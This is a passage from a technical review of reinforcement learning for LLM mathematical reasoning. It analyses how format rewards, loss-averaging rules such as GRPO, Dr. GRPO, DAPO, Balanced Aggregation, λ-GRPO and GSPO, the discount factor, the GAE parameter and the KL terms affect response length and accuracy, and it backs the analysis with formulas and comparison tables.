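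Both runs had a format reward, so having one isn't enough to make a model stop, and the rule has to cover stopping. But the stricter rule also added the answer tags, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the end token. A model that has to close an answer block may learn more easily where a response ends.

It is also unclear how heavily the rule penalized a response that failed to stop. *Ring-Zero*'s published formula adds the points for accuracy and format, so such a response would still earn one point if it were correct. Elsewhere, the paper states that only properly terminated responses received any credit. If so, the format rule was a condition for any reward, much like the strict checker in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

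Most of the SimpleRL-Zoo models had low truncation rates without such a rule, perhaps partly because of the checker. Many public checkers, including two that Lyu examined, grade the last boxed answer in a response. If a model solves the problem, then invents another and boxes an answer to that too, such a checker will grade the second answer. The correctness reward therefore favours stopping after the first answer. It would not discourage garbled text without a box in this way.

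A badly chosen stopping rule can do more harm than good. *PrAg-PO* describes a format reward, also meant to prevent trailing gibberish, that required fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer. It could make training collapse early and greatly reduce accuracy. Ring-Zero's rule allowed no text after the answer block, so strictness alone can't explain the different outcomes. The position of the answer may matter more. An answer block is designed to come at the end of the response, but a box often appears in the middle of a closing sentence, so a 70-character limit could reject a sensible ending.

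### Numbered steps at a trillion parameters

Models can also develop a regular layout within the reasoning itself. *Ring-Zero* reports that its trillion-parameter model began to divide its work into numbered steps with headings, summaries and checks. In one sample response to a probability problem, the model first examines the given formula, simplifies it and confirms that the probabilities add up to one. It later tests its result at a point where the correct value is known and checks it again by a different method.

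The 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to work this way. The larger model may well have been more likely to produce organised solutions from the start, and a correctness reward would reinforce those solutions if they were right more often.

The numbered steps were partly prompted, however. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, which makes a heading such as "Step 1" a natural way to begin. Pretraining data also contains many textbook solutions in this style. Even a model that numbers every step could leave its answer where the checker won't find it, so the result doesn't show that large models need no reward for answer placement or for stopping.

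### Separating the template, the checker and the reward

Existing experiments change too many things at once to show how much a format reward adds. Open-Reasoner-Zero combined a strict checker with a template that opens the first tag. SimpleRL-Zoo gave different prompts to different models, and its penalty could override a correct answer. Ring-Zero compared two format rewards but had no run without one.

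A cleaner test would keep the base model and template fixed and train with a strict and a lenient checker, each with and without a bonus for format. If tag use rose just as much with the lenient checker and no bonus, the strict checker would be unnecessary, and the likely cause would be the template or the base model's existing tendencies. If it rose only with the strict checker, the correctness reward would be teaching the format through the checker. Adding the bonus to the strict checker would then show whether a separate reward has any further effect. A fifth run could use SimpleRL-Zoo's penalty, which gives −1 to any response outside the format. With that penalty, the choice of checker makes no difference if both look for the same format.

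The researchers would need to record answer placement, tag use and stopping separately, and to score every finished model with the same lenient extractor so that better placement isn't mistaken for better mathematics. They would also need several random seeds, since Hou's two runs with the box prompt differed in final accuracy by a factor of seven. At least one base model should rarely follow the template before training. Qwen2.5-7B already followed SimpleRL-Zoo's format at the start, which leaves little room to see how a model learns the format.

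## Which way of averaging the loss makes responses longer

Two experiments had opposite results. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by response length, responses stopped growing once the reward gains slowed. In the *Ring-Zero* comparison, response length stayed flat with the division and grew without it.

| | Liu and colleagues | *Ring-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ling-2.5-flash-Base (104 billion parameters) |
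| Length with the division | Kept growing | Flat |
| Length without the division | Grew, then levelled off | Grew |
| Division by the standard deviation | Only in the GRPO run | In both runs |
| KL penalty | None | β = 0.0001 |
| Token limit | Set in the code, not given in the paper | 4k at first, doubling every 800 steps |
| Reward | 1 or 0 for correctness | One point for correctness, one for format |

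The last four entries for Ring-Zero are the general settings of its first training stage, during which the team ran the comparison.

Neither test fully isolates the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation at the same time. Ring-Zero's first-stage formula adds up the KL penalty over all tokens. If the team divided only the reward term by length, the penalty would have become hundreds or thousands of times stronger relative to the reward term, and that alone could have kept length flat. Dividing both terms would avoid this problem, but the description of the experiment doesn't specify which the team did.

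Ring-Zero calls its first-stage loss "token-level", but the published formula adds up all the token terms without dividing the sum, so it treats length exactly as Dr. GRPO does. The Ring-Zero team therefore adopted equal token weights to make responses grow, although the Dr. GRPO team adopted the same weights to stop that growth.

### The three averaging rules

Let $S_i$ be the sum of the clipped token terms in response *i*, which has $|o_i|$ tokens. For a group of *G* responses, the three rules are

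$$J_{\text{response}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{|o_i|},\qquad J_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G}S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|},\qquad J_{\text{constant}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{C}$$

Per-response averaging divides each response's summed loss by its length. Token-level averaging divides the group's total loss by the number of tokens in the group. The constant divisor *C* is a number the developer fixes in advance, such as the token limit. The table shows the weight of a single token in the four-response group from earlier, with *C* set to 3,000.

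| Response | Per-response | Token-level | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1/800 | 1/3,000 | 1/12,000 |
| 400 tokens | 1/1,600 | 1/3,000 | 1/12,000 |
| 800 tokens | 1/3,200 | 1/3,000 | 1/12,000 |
| 1,600 tokens | 1/6,400 | 1/3,000 | 1/12,000 |

Token-level averaging and the constant divisor both weight all the tokens in a group equally, but with token-level averaging that weight depends on the group's total length. If the longest response ran to 4,600 tokens instead of 1,600, the group's total would double from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens. Token-level averaging would then halve the weight of every token, while the constant divisor would leave it unchanged. With only one response per group, token-level averaging would be identical to per-response averaging.

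Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, write all three rules as one formula. (They are not the Wang and colleagues of the survey cited earlier.) They start from token-level averaging and multiply each response's loss by a factor *f*:

$$f_{\text{response}}=\frac{\mu}{|o_i|},\qquad f_{\text{token}}=1,\qquad f_{\text{constant}}=\mu$$

Here μ is the average response length in the group, and the formula leaves out *C*, which only rescales the whole loss. Because μ is the same for every response in a group, Wang and colleagues treat Dr. GRPO's rule as equivalent to token-level averaging and don't test it separately.

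That is right within a group, but the mean response length μ varies between questions. If responses average 500 tokens on one question and 2,000 on another, token-level averaging gives each token on the first question four times as much weight. The constant divisor weights all tokens equally, so questions with long responses have more influence on training than they do under token-level averaging. Since hard questions tend to produce long responses, the choice between the two rules may still affect length.

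### Sign-length coupling

When every token has equal weight, the total influence of correct responses relative to wrong ones depends on how long each kind is. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this side effect sign-length coupling in *Balanced Aggregation*.

Suppose *k* of the *G* responses are correct. GRPO's advantages are then

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

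Per-response averaging lets each response count once, whatever its length. The *k* correct responses have a combined pull of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and the wrong ones have exactly the same pull in the other direction. With equal token weights, each response counts once per token, and the two pulls become

$$\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar T_{\text{correct}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar T_{\text{wrong}}$$

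where $\bar T$ is the average length of the correct or wrong responses. The table gives the pulls for the usual four-response group and for one in which the correct response is the longest. It leaves out divisors that all the responses in a group share.

| Correct response | Wrong responses | Per-response: correct, wrong | Equal token weights: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens | 1.73, 1.73 | 346, 1,617 |
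| 1,600 tokens | 200, 400 and 800 tokens | 1.73, 1.73 | 2,771, 808 |

When all tokens have equal weight, the wrong responses in the first group affect the update almost five times as much as the correct one, while in the second group the correct response affects it more than three times as much as the wrong ones.

Without division by length, both correct and wrong responses accumulate stronger gradient signals as they get longer. Ring-Zero explains the growth it saw by the effect on correct responses, writing that "longer correct responses accumulate stronger gradient signals". That effect dominates in the second group. In the first group, the 1,600-token failure alone has a pull of 924 against it, while the correct response has only 346 in its favour, so the update discourages length.

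Ring-Zero's explanation works only if correct responses tend to be longer than wrong ones to the same question, which may well have been the case. A base model that starts with short answers can gain a lot from working through more steps, and the team raised the token limit during training, so long attempts had room to finish. But the curves for this comparison show only the reward and the average length, so they can't confirm that correct responses were longer.

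### Equal tokens or equal responses

Whether sign-length coupling is a bias depends on how much influence a long response should have. Equal token weights are correct according to the policy gradient derivation behind Dr. GRPO. Under that derivation, a long wrong response should have a large total effect because it contains many choices that the model could have made differently. Huang and colleagues instead want correct and wrong responses to have equal influence, and by that standard equal token weights are biased but per-response averaging is not.

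A rule that sets token weights by response length alone can treat both tokens and responses equally only when all the responses are the same length. Let *w*(*L*) be the weight of each token in a response of length *L*. Treating tokens equally requires *w*(*L*) to be the same for every length, while treating responses equally requires *L* × *w*(*L*) to be the same. If one response has 200 tokens and another has 1,600, weighting tokens equally gives the longer response eight times the total weight, and weighting responses equally gives each of its tokens an eighth of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

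An update can't both follow the gradient of average reward and give every response the same influence. Per-response averaging departs from that gradient, but Schwab proved that this doesn't always lower accuracy.

### Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise. Their rule averages over tokens separately among the correct and the wrong responses, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each set:

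$$J_{\text{balanced}}=\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{correct}}S_i}{\sum_{\text{correct}}|o_i|}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{wrong}}S_i}{\sum_{\text{wrong}}|o_i|}$$

The table shows the total pull of each response in the original group. Only the relative sizes within a column matter.

| Tokens | Answer | Per-response | Equal token weights | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | correct | +1.73 | +346 | +1.73 |
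| 400 | wrong | −0.58 | −231 | −0.25 |
| 800 | wrong | −0.58 | −462 | −0.49 |
| 1,600 | wrong | −0.58 | −924 | −0.99 |

The wrong responses add up to −1.73, which matches the correct response in size, but the longest failure now accounts for more than half of the penalty instead of a third. This removes the lighter penalty on long failures that Liu and colleagues object to, at least relative to short failures.

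The balanced rule doesn't restore the policy gradient. If all four responses share the same opening, their contributions for that opening should cancel, as they do when all tokens have equal weight. Under the balanced rule, they instead add up to about +0.0068 per token, slightly more than the +0.0061 under per-response averaging.

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules within the DAPO algorithm, keeping the sampling, clipping and advantages the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 8,192. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses to each of 128 questions. The two training sets were DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 mathematics problems, and Polaris, which has about 53,000. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, first at the best point in training and then at the last step.

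| Training set and model | Per-response | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

The balanced rule finished with the highest accuracy in three of the four settings, and token-level averaging lost the most accuracy after its peak in all four. The best scores during training differ by at most 1.3 points, so the balanced rule's main advantage is stability late in training.

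Huang and colleagues also conclude that token-level averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. They reason that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, so giving them all equal weight does more harm, while Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between correct and wrong responses, which strengthens the coupling. The explanation is plausible, but the scores fit their conclusion only loosely. On DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with higher accuracy under per-response averaging, and on Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B reached a slightly higher peak under token-level averaging.

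The experiments compare accuracy, so they don't directly settle which rule makes responses longer, but one measurement is relevant. During the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the loss stayed close to zero under per-response and balanced averaging but well above zero under token-level averaging. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of a skewed update.

The gap comes mostly from how the loss is averaged. Before the model's probabilities change, every token's ratio is 1, so the token-level loss is the average advantage over all tokens with its sign reversed. For the original four-response group, that is (1,617 − 346)/3,000, or about 0.42. Per-response averaging always gives zero at that point because the advantages in a group add up to zero. A loss above zero therefore doesn't mean that the update is faulty.

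The result shows that wrong responses were generally longer than correct ones to the same question. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because the advantages cancel within each group. The limit of 2,048 tokens probably contributed, since a response that reaches it without an answer is both wrong and as long as the limit allows. In these runs, weighting tokens equally should have pushed towards shorter responses. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found and contradicts Ring-Zero's explanation.

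### Growth without the division

Responses can grow even when the loss isn't divided by response length. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used token-level averaging with a reward for correctness alone, and length rose in nine of its ten models. The paper mentions removing the division because of its length bias. Without comparison runs that kept the division, we can't tell whether it would have added to the growth or reduced it.

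Liu and colleagues' list of code that divides by length includes the earlier SimpleRL-Zero, which used PPO, but not SimpleRL-Zoo. It also includes verl, the software library that SimpleRL-Zoo adapted. However, SimpleRL-Zoo reports that verl's default GRPO loss already left out the division, and Huang and colleagues also describe token-level averaging as verl's default. The papers may have examined different versions or functions, and they may also have applied different tests. Liu and colleagues check whether the divisor is a constant. A loss that divides by the total number of tokens in a batch would fail their test because that total varies, even though the loss weights every token in the batch equally.

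Open-Reasoner-Zero's PPO code is also on the list, but it is harder to classify because the effect of averaging over tokens depends on how the software arranges the data. Many training programs pack several responses into one row to save computation. If each row holds a single response, averaging over the row is per-response averaging. If a 200-token response and a 1,600-token one share a row, each token gets a weight of 1/1,800, so tokens in the short response no longer get more weight than tokens in the long one.

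If the software also fills every row with nearly the same number of tokens, the divisor is almost constant and the length bias nearly disappears, much as in pretraining. Liu and colleagues discuss packing only for pretraining. Unless we know how Open-Reasoner-Zero's loss treats packed rows, the growth in its response length isn't clear evidence about training with or without the division.

### DAPO's argument and a learned weighting

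DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, replaced per-response averaging with token-level averaging because per-response averaging gives too little weight to the tokens of long responses. As a result, the model learns little from each step of a long, correct solution and gets little correction for each token of a long response that has degenerated into repetition. In the original four-response group, the 1,600-token failure accounts for a third of the penalty under per-response averaging and 57% under token-level averaging.

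Stronger learning from long correct solutions should make responses longer, while stronger correction of long failures should make them shorter. Ring-Zero's explanation relies on the first effect, and the case for Dr. GRPO relies mostly on the second. DAPO's argument gives a reason to prefer token-level averaging, but it can't be used to predict which effect will be larger.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a rule in advance by letting the training software learn one. Their method, λ-GRPO, starts from token-level averaging and multiplies each response's loss by a factor that depends on its length:

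$$h_i=1+r\,\frac{|o_i|-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad f_i=G\cdot\frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{h_j^{\lambda}}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the lengths in the group, and *r*, which limits the size of the adjustment, is 1/9 in the experiments. When λ is zero, every factor is 1 and the rule is token-level averaging. Long responses get more weight when λ is positive and less when it is negative. The software starts λ at zero and adjusts it by gradient descent along with the model.

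λ-GRPO stays close to token-level averaging unless λ moves far from zero. With λ at 1, the factors in the original four-response group range from 0.89 for the shortest response to 1.19 for the longest. In the same notation, per-response averaging gives factors from 3.75 for the shortest to 0.47 for the longest.

Training adjusts λ to raise the objective, and it can do this by shifting weight from wrong responses to correct ones. If the wrong responses in a group are longer, lowering λ raises the objective by giving them less weight, even if the model hasn't improved. The learned value therefore depends on whether the correct or the wrong responses are longer, and it may not be the value that improves the model most.

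Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models for 160 steps on about 8,500 MATH problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box and −1 for a wrong answer without a box. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Per-response | Token-level | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
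| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 51.9 | 53.5 |

The two fixed rules are nearly tied at every size, and λ-GRPO is one to two points ahead of both. The rules also made little difference to length. For the 3B model, responses under per-response averaging peaked near 950 tokens in the first few steps and then settled at 680–700, compared with 660–690 under the other two rules. The direction of this difference agrees with Liu and colleagues, but the gap is tiny, and no run showed sustained growth in length that a loss rule could amplify. The low token limit and the extra penalty for responses cut off before they box an answer may have prevented such growth.

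### Length bias in GSPO

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is a variant of GRPO in which the division by length is less visible. GRPO compares old and new probabilities token by token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps it on the same scale for short and long responses. It also introduces a factor of $1/|o_i|$ into the gradient, so each token in a long response counts for less, as under per-response averaging.

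*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that this bias does more harm in GSPO than in GRPO because GSPO clips whole responses at once. With the paper's settings, a wrong response stops contributing when its ratio falls below 0.998, and a correct one when its ratio rises above 1.0025. The limit for wrong responses is closer to 1, so they drop out sooner. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shortest of them.

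The test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images as well as text. In two runs that differed only in the loss, GRPO made responses longer and GSPO made them progressively shorter. Both losses divide by length, so that division alone can't determine whether responses get longer or shorter. The paper's explanation is consistent with this result, but the experiments don't vary the clipping bounds separately.

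Even GSPO's effect depended on the questions, as responses grew under it when the researchers added to the training data mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning. The pattern was milder in Ring-Zero's comparison of algorithms on its 104-billion-parameter model, where responses grew very little under GSPO and faster under DAPO than under GRPO.

The proposed correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the factor of $1/|o_i|$, so every token has equal weight except for the effects of the ratio and the clipping. The table compares the two algorithms after training on the DAPO-17k problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

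| Starting model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

Removing the division made responses 51% longer for the base model and 63% longer for the larger one, and accuracy also improved. Both algorithms used the same reward, which included half a point for format and a length penalty that began only at 28,672 tokens. This result is the clearest support for Ring-Zero's side of the dispute, although GSPO's clipping may make the division shorten responses more than it would in GRPO.

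### A possible reconciliation

Four projects have compared response length with and without the division during zero RL.

| Source | Starting model | Token limit | Effect of removing the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not given in the paper | Shorter |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | Almost none |
| *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | 32,768 | Longer |
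| *Ring-Zero* | Ling-2.5-flash-Base, 104B | 4k, rising during the stage | Longer |

Removing the division lengthened responses in the two projects with larger models and higher limits on response length. Four results are too few to establish a pattern, especially when the algorithms and rewards also differ. But the same division could have opposite effects depending on which responses vary most in length. The explanation below is an inference from the formulas, and none of these projects tested it.

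Suppose that a model has the same probability *p* of stopping after every token. In a response of length *L*, it continues *L* − 1 times and then stops. If training slightly raises the log-odds of stopping, the log-probability of that response changes at a rate of 1 − *pL*, so responses shorter than 1/*p* tokens become more likely and longer ones less likely.

To find the effect of a whole group, multiply this rate by each response's advantage and token weight, then add up the results. Because the advantages add up to zero, part of each sum cancels:

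$$\text{equal token weights: }-p\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i|o_i|\qquad\qquad\text{per-response: }\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

A positive result makes the model stop sooner, and a negative one makes it write more. With equal token weights, responses get longer if the correct ones have the higher average length. With per-response averaging, they get longer if the correct ones have the higher harmonic mean length, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/length. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the shortest responses, so for lengths of 400, 800 and 1,600 it is 686, while the ordinary mean is 933.

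| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Ordinary means: correct, wrong | Harmonic means: correct, wrong | Equal token weights | Per-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400, 800, 1,600 | 200, 933 | 200, 686 | Shorter | Shorter |
| 1,600 | 200, 400, 800 | 1,600, 467 | 1,600, 343 | Longer | Longer |
| 800 | 400, 800, 1,600 | 800, 933 | 800, 686 | Shorter | Longer |
| 200, 1,600 | 600, 600 | 900, 600 | 356, 600 | Longer | Shorter |

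The rules agree in the first two groups because the correct response is either the shortest or the longest. They disagree in the third group, in the way that Liu and colleagues found, because the wrong responses vary widely in length and a long failure raises their ordinary mean much more than their harmonic mean. The fourth group resembles Ring-Zero's result, with correct responses ranging from a quick answer to a long derivation. If all the correct responses had one length and all the wrong ones had another, the rules would always move length in the same direction. Balanced Aggregation also compares ordinary means, so in this model it moves length the same way as equal token weights.

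The token limit could help decide which case applies. Under a low limit, long attempts often end without an answer, so the longest responses are wrong. Under a high limit, more of them finish and some are correct. A small model whose reasoning often goes wrong would resemble the third group, and a stronger one with enough tokens to finish would resemble the fourth.

This account is at best a first approximation, because real models don't stop at random and much of the growth in response length comes from changes in how they work through a problem. Researchers could test it using saved training samples. They could compare the ordinary and harmonic mean lengths of correct and wrong responses to each question before a run begins, then check whether the comparison predicts which loss makes the model's responses longer.

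## Training settings that change length under the same reward

Besides the form of the loss, several other settings can change response length while the reward stays the same. These include the training questions, how credit is spread over a response's tokens, whether the model is held close to a reference model, how many responses are sampled, and which model training starts from.

Some of these settings amount to reward shaping, because they make a correct response worth more or less depending on its length. Others change only which responses the model learns from.

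### Harder questions and larger datasets

*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same correctness reward on easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 problems each. Both models wrote longer responses when trained on the hard set than on the easy one, but only Qwen2.5-7B was also more accurate.

Mistral-7B's accuracy got worse as the problems got harder. On the hard set, its responses grew much longer without any gain in accuracy, and training collapsed. The paper's explanation is that the model rarely earned a reward. If each response to a hard problem had a 2% chance of being correct, about 85% of groups of eight would contain no correct response, so those groups would provide no information about what works.

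Qwen2.5-7B ended up less accurate when trained on easier data, and on the easiest set its responses got shorter during training. The base model already solves most grade-school problems, so longer reasoning could do little to improve its accuracy on them.

The starting model also influences how problem difficulty affects response length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* trained a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and length fell on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. The model's initial responses were very long, so there was a lot of room to shorten them.

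In another experiment, PPO training on only eight MATH problems cut the same model's average MATH500 response from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The reward may have contributed to the shorter responses. It gave −1 for a missing boxed answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, which makes long attempts riskier, as SimpleRL-Zoo's format penalty may also have done.

Hu and colleagues varied the dataset size in Open-Reasoner-Zero from the 7,500 MATH training problems to their own collection of 57,000. More data gave higher reward and longer responses. At 128 questions per step, as in the main runs, one pass through the MATH problems would take about 59 steps, and one pass through the larger collection about 445. Once a model has mastered a small set, it has little left to learn from it, so its responses may stop getting longer when its accuracy stops improving. But the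 larger collection also included more competition problems, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of their difficulty.

### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. If the only reward comes at the end of a response with *T* tokens, its value at the first token is approximately

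$$\gamma^T R$$

A correct answer is worth 1 at any length when the discount factor γ is 1, but when γ is 0.999, it is worth about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.02 after 4,000. A method that always succeeds in 4,000 tokens is then worth about the same as one that succeeds 5% of the time in 1,000. The answer checker still gives 1 or 0, but discounting adds a length penalty to the training objective.

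The penalty can be mild if γ is close enough to 1. Suppose a short method takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, while a long one takes 4,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. The long method is still worth more with γ at 0.9999 (0.40 against 0.36), but much less with γ at 0.999 (0.01 against 0.15).

Hu and colleagues found that a discount factor γ below 1 shortened responses and made it hard to improve final performance, so they kept γ at 1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that nearly all software for training language models also sets γ to 1, and describes lower values as a largely unexplored way to control length.

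*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the idea with GRPO. It multiplied the correctness reward by γ raised to the number of reasoning tokens and left a separate format reward undiscounted. The table compares models trained without and with the discount.

| Model and test | Accuracy, without → with | Average tokens, without → with |
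|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B-Instruct, MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |

The discount shortened responses by 20% or more in each of these cases, with little consistent effect on accuracy. Accuracy stayed similar partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. Among the values that at least matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy, they kept the one that gave the shortest responses. In some comparisons they also gave the discounted runs more responses per question to even out the number of training tokens, which may itself have helped accuracy. When they varied γ for Qwen3-1.7B, lower values reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

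Their mathematical analysis explains both results. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its successful responses average *L* tokens, then for γ near 1 the discounted objective is approximately

$$p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

Accuracy matters most, and length only decides between methods that are almost equally accurate. As γ falls, length matters more and can outweigh a real difference in *p*. Under the formula, a discount is also nearly the same as subtracting a small penalty for each token of a successful response.

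A discount, like the length factor by which Li and colleagues multiply the reward, has no effect when every response in a group is wrong but favours shorter responses when all are right. Even with γ at 0.9999, GRPO would give four correct responses of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens advantages ranging from +1.05 for the shortest to −1.57 for the longest.

Hu and colleagues may have seen worse results because they started from base models, which had not yet learned to write long solutions. Ayoub and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models that could already solve many of the problems, so training had more excess length to remove. Even with these models, discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered GSM8K scores by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or zeros from long numbers.

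A lower discount factor can also change how a model works through a problem. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), lowering it made a fine-tuned Llama model switch approaches more often and quickly abandon any that didn't seem to lead directly to an answer. That experiment also used a length-based reward and a repetition penalty, so the discount factor wasn't the only influence on length.

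### The GAE parameter

PPO has a second setting, λ, which controls how far credit travels back from the end of a response. It belongs to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method PPO uses to compute a separate advantage for each token:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction, before token *t*, of the eventual reward, and $r_t$ is zero except at the last token. When γ is 1, $\delta_t$ is the change in the prediction after token *t*, except at the last token, where it is the actual reward minus the last prediction.

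When λ is also 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that token. When λ is 0.95, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so an early token's advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

Lowering λ shrinks the influence of a distant reward, as a discount does, but unlike a discount it favours no particular length when the value model is accurate. Later changes in the value model's predictions then average out to zero, so a lower λ makes the advantages less noisy. Errors in the value model can push length in either direction.

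Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe a case in which such errors shortened responses. They trained a lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with λ at 0.95 and a reward of 1 or −1, and its responses quickly became much shorter and less accurate. The value model had started as a reward model, trained to score only complete responses, and it gave low scores to incomplete ones. Its predictions therefore rose as a response went on, regardless of the work's quality. This inflated the advantages of early tokens and favoured shorter responses. The collapse disappeared when the team trained the value model on responses from the unchanged starting model before beginning PPO.

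Hu and colleagues compared λ at 1 and 0.95 in Open-Reasoner-Zero. With λ at 1, reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.8, and length stayed at a reasonable level. With λ at 0.95, reward rose slowly, and both reward and length fluctuated. They concluded that 1 was best, but Yuan and colleagues got a different result when they pretrained the value model, kept λ at 1 for its own training, and varied λ only in the advantages used to update the language model.

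| λ for the language model | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The quality of the value model may explain the disagreement. Open-Reasoner-Zero's value model began with a randomly initialised output layer and learned during the run, so relying on its predictions was riskier. In many PPO implementations, lowering λ also makes the value model learn partly from its own earlier predictions. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that training was more stable when the value model learned from the final reward instead, even with λ at 0.99 for the language model. Hu and colleagues' published formula already trains the value model on the final reward, so learning from its own predictions would be a problem only if their code differs from the formula.

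A fixed λ also treats long and short responses differently. At 0.99, the last δ has a weight of about 37% at a token 100 positions earlier and 0.004% at one 1,000 positions earlier. Qi and colleagues therefore set λ separately for each response of length *L*:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

This gives the last δ a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, whatever the response length. With α at 0.4, the weight is about 8%. *VAPO* (2025), an earlier PPO variant with the same formula, set α at 0.05, which makes the weight about two in a billion, so its early tokens depend on the value model at every length. Still, removing the length adjustment lowered its mathematics score from 60 to 45. Treating long and short responses equally can evidently matter more than a direct link to the final reward.

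*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that setting λ below 1 makes PPO favour longer responses when the reward is negative. The paper tested this by training the distilled 1.5B model on four problems that the model never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell.

The proposed mechanism depends on averaging the loss over each response. With λ at 0.95, most of the penalty falls on the last few dozen tokens, so its total is about the same at any length. If the value model predicts zero throughout, the average penalty per token is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.0025 for a 4,000-token one. But a value model that had learned to predict −0.5 would make every δ zero and remove the pressure toward longer responses. The growth in length is therefore weak evidence about the reward, which was the same for every response.

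### The KL term

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the 7B model close to a reference model: a separate KL term in the loss, and a KL penalty subtracted from the reward. The model was more accurate and wrote longer responses without either. In *Ring-Zero*, by contrast, the 104B model's run collapsed without a KL term and stayed stable with one.

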